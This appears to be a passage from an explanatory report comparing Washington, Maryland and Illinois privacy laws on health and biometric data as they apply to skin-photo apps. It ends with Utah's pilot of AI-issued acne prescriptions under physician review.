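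Selling health data requires a signed authorisation that names the seller and the buyer, describes the data and explains the purpose. The authorisation expires after a year, and the company can't require people to sign it in order to use its service. Exchanging data for something valuable other than money also counts as a sale. If AdCo gave Example Skin cheaper ads in return for consultation events, that could be a sale, and few people would sign an authorisation for it.

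Washington residents can sue under the state's My Health My Data Act, but only through its consumer protection law, which requires an injury to their business or property. Someone who paid for an app because it promised privacy might qualify. Someone who uploaded an acne selfie to a free app that then used it for training has probably lost no money, and embarrassment alone does not count as an injury to business or property. The first private suit under the act was filed in February 2025 against Amazon, over location data collected through code in other companies' apps.

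Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' use of personal data since April 2026. A company may collect, use or share sensitive data, including health data, only if this is strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested. It may not sell sensitive data, even with the consumer's consent.

That makes Maryland stricter than Washington, and in one respect stricter than the GDPR. Even if a user in Baltimore ticked "Yes" to training, Example Skin might not be allowed to train on her photo, because it can check her mole without doing so. The developer could try to rely on the law's exceptions for some internal uses, or offer photo donation as a separate service, as Google did with SCIN. The rule protects people who don't read consent screens, but it may make it harder to collect the photos of darker skin that classifiers lack.

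Maryland's law generally applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 residents, or 10,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling data. A new skin app may have too few users there to be covered. Only the state can enforce the law, and until April 2027 it may give a company time to fix a violation before taking action.

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act is much narrower. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of hand or face geometry, but excludes ordinary photographs, so it doesn't protect a close-up of a mole. An acne app that measures the distances between a user's eyes, nose and mouth to divide her face into zones could be scanning her face geometry, although courts disagree about whether the Act covers a scan that can't identify her.

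If the law applies, the company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be electronic. It may not sell the scan. Users can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. Since an amendment in August 2024, someone who has taken many selfies with the same app can recover only once.

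The law's health-care exception could remove much of this protection from skin apps. It excludes information captured from "a patient in a health care setting" and information collected for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA. Federal judges in Illinois have applied the first part to websites where shoppers try on glasses virtually, reasoning that glasses are medical devices. A telehealth company that examines acne has a stronger claim to the exception than a glasses shop, while an app that recommends moisturiser has a weaker one. A developer that tells its users "this is not medical advice" would also look inconsistent if it argued in court that they were patients.

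A developer can also reduce its legal risk by keeping the scan on the phone. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected claims over Apple's face and fingerprint recognition because users' devices, not Apple, held the data. This reasoning would help an app like Clarify when it locates a face on the iPhone, but would not cover any face measurements it later makes on a server.

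| | Washington | Maryland | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole close-up | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Acne selfie | Covered | Covered | Only if the app scans face geometry, and perhaps not if the user is a patient |
| Training on the photo | Separate consent | Only if strictly necessary for the requested service | Written release if there is a face scan |
| Sale | Signed authorisation, valid for a year | Banned | Banned for face scans |
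| Smallest companies | Covered | Mostly exempt | Covered |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, with an injury to business or property | Not under this law | Yes, without further harm |

Washington's law has the widest reach of the three because it covers companies of every size and may protect people who live elsewhere if a company processes their data in Washington. Illinois's law is the easiest for users to enforce but covers the fewest skin photos. Washington and Maryland exempt health information that HIPAA already protects, so neither law adds much protection for the photo in the dermatologist's portal. The three laws usually wouldn't help the woman in Ohio, who would depend on the FTC and Ohio's consumer law instead. Ohio has now joined the case against Hims under that law.

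### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a service that does not clearly fit any of these categories. On 5 October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions retrospectively up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

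It is unclear whether patients must send photos, or whether the state has set special conditions for keeping or training on them. If Nolla collects photos, the system of checks gives it a reason to keep them for at least a while, because a physician can't properly review an acne diagnosis without seeing the photos the AI analyzed. That would justify storing the photos for the review but not adding them to a training dataset.

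The pilot can't exempt Nolla from federal law. HIPAA would apply if the service bills insurers electronically or works for a provider that does. Otherwise, the FTC could act if the company broke a promise about photos. Utah's privacy law would add little. It covers only businesses with at least $25 million in annual revenue, and it requires them to give people notice and a chance to opt out before using sensitive data, whereas Washington requires consent. Utah's stricter 2025 rules against selling or sharing what people tell mental health chatbots don't cover an AI that treats acne.
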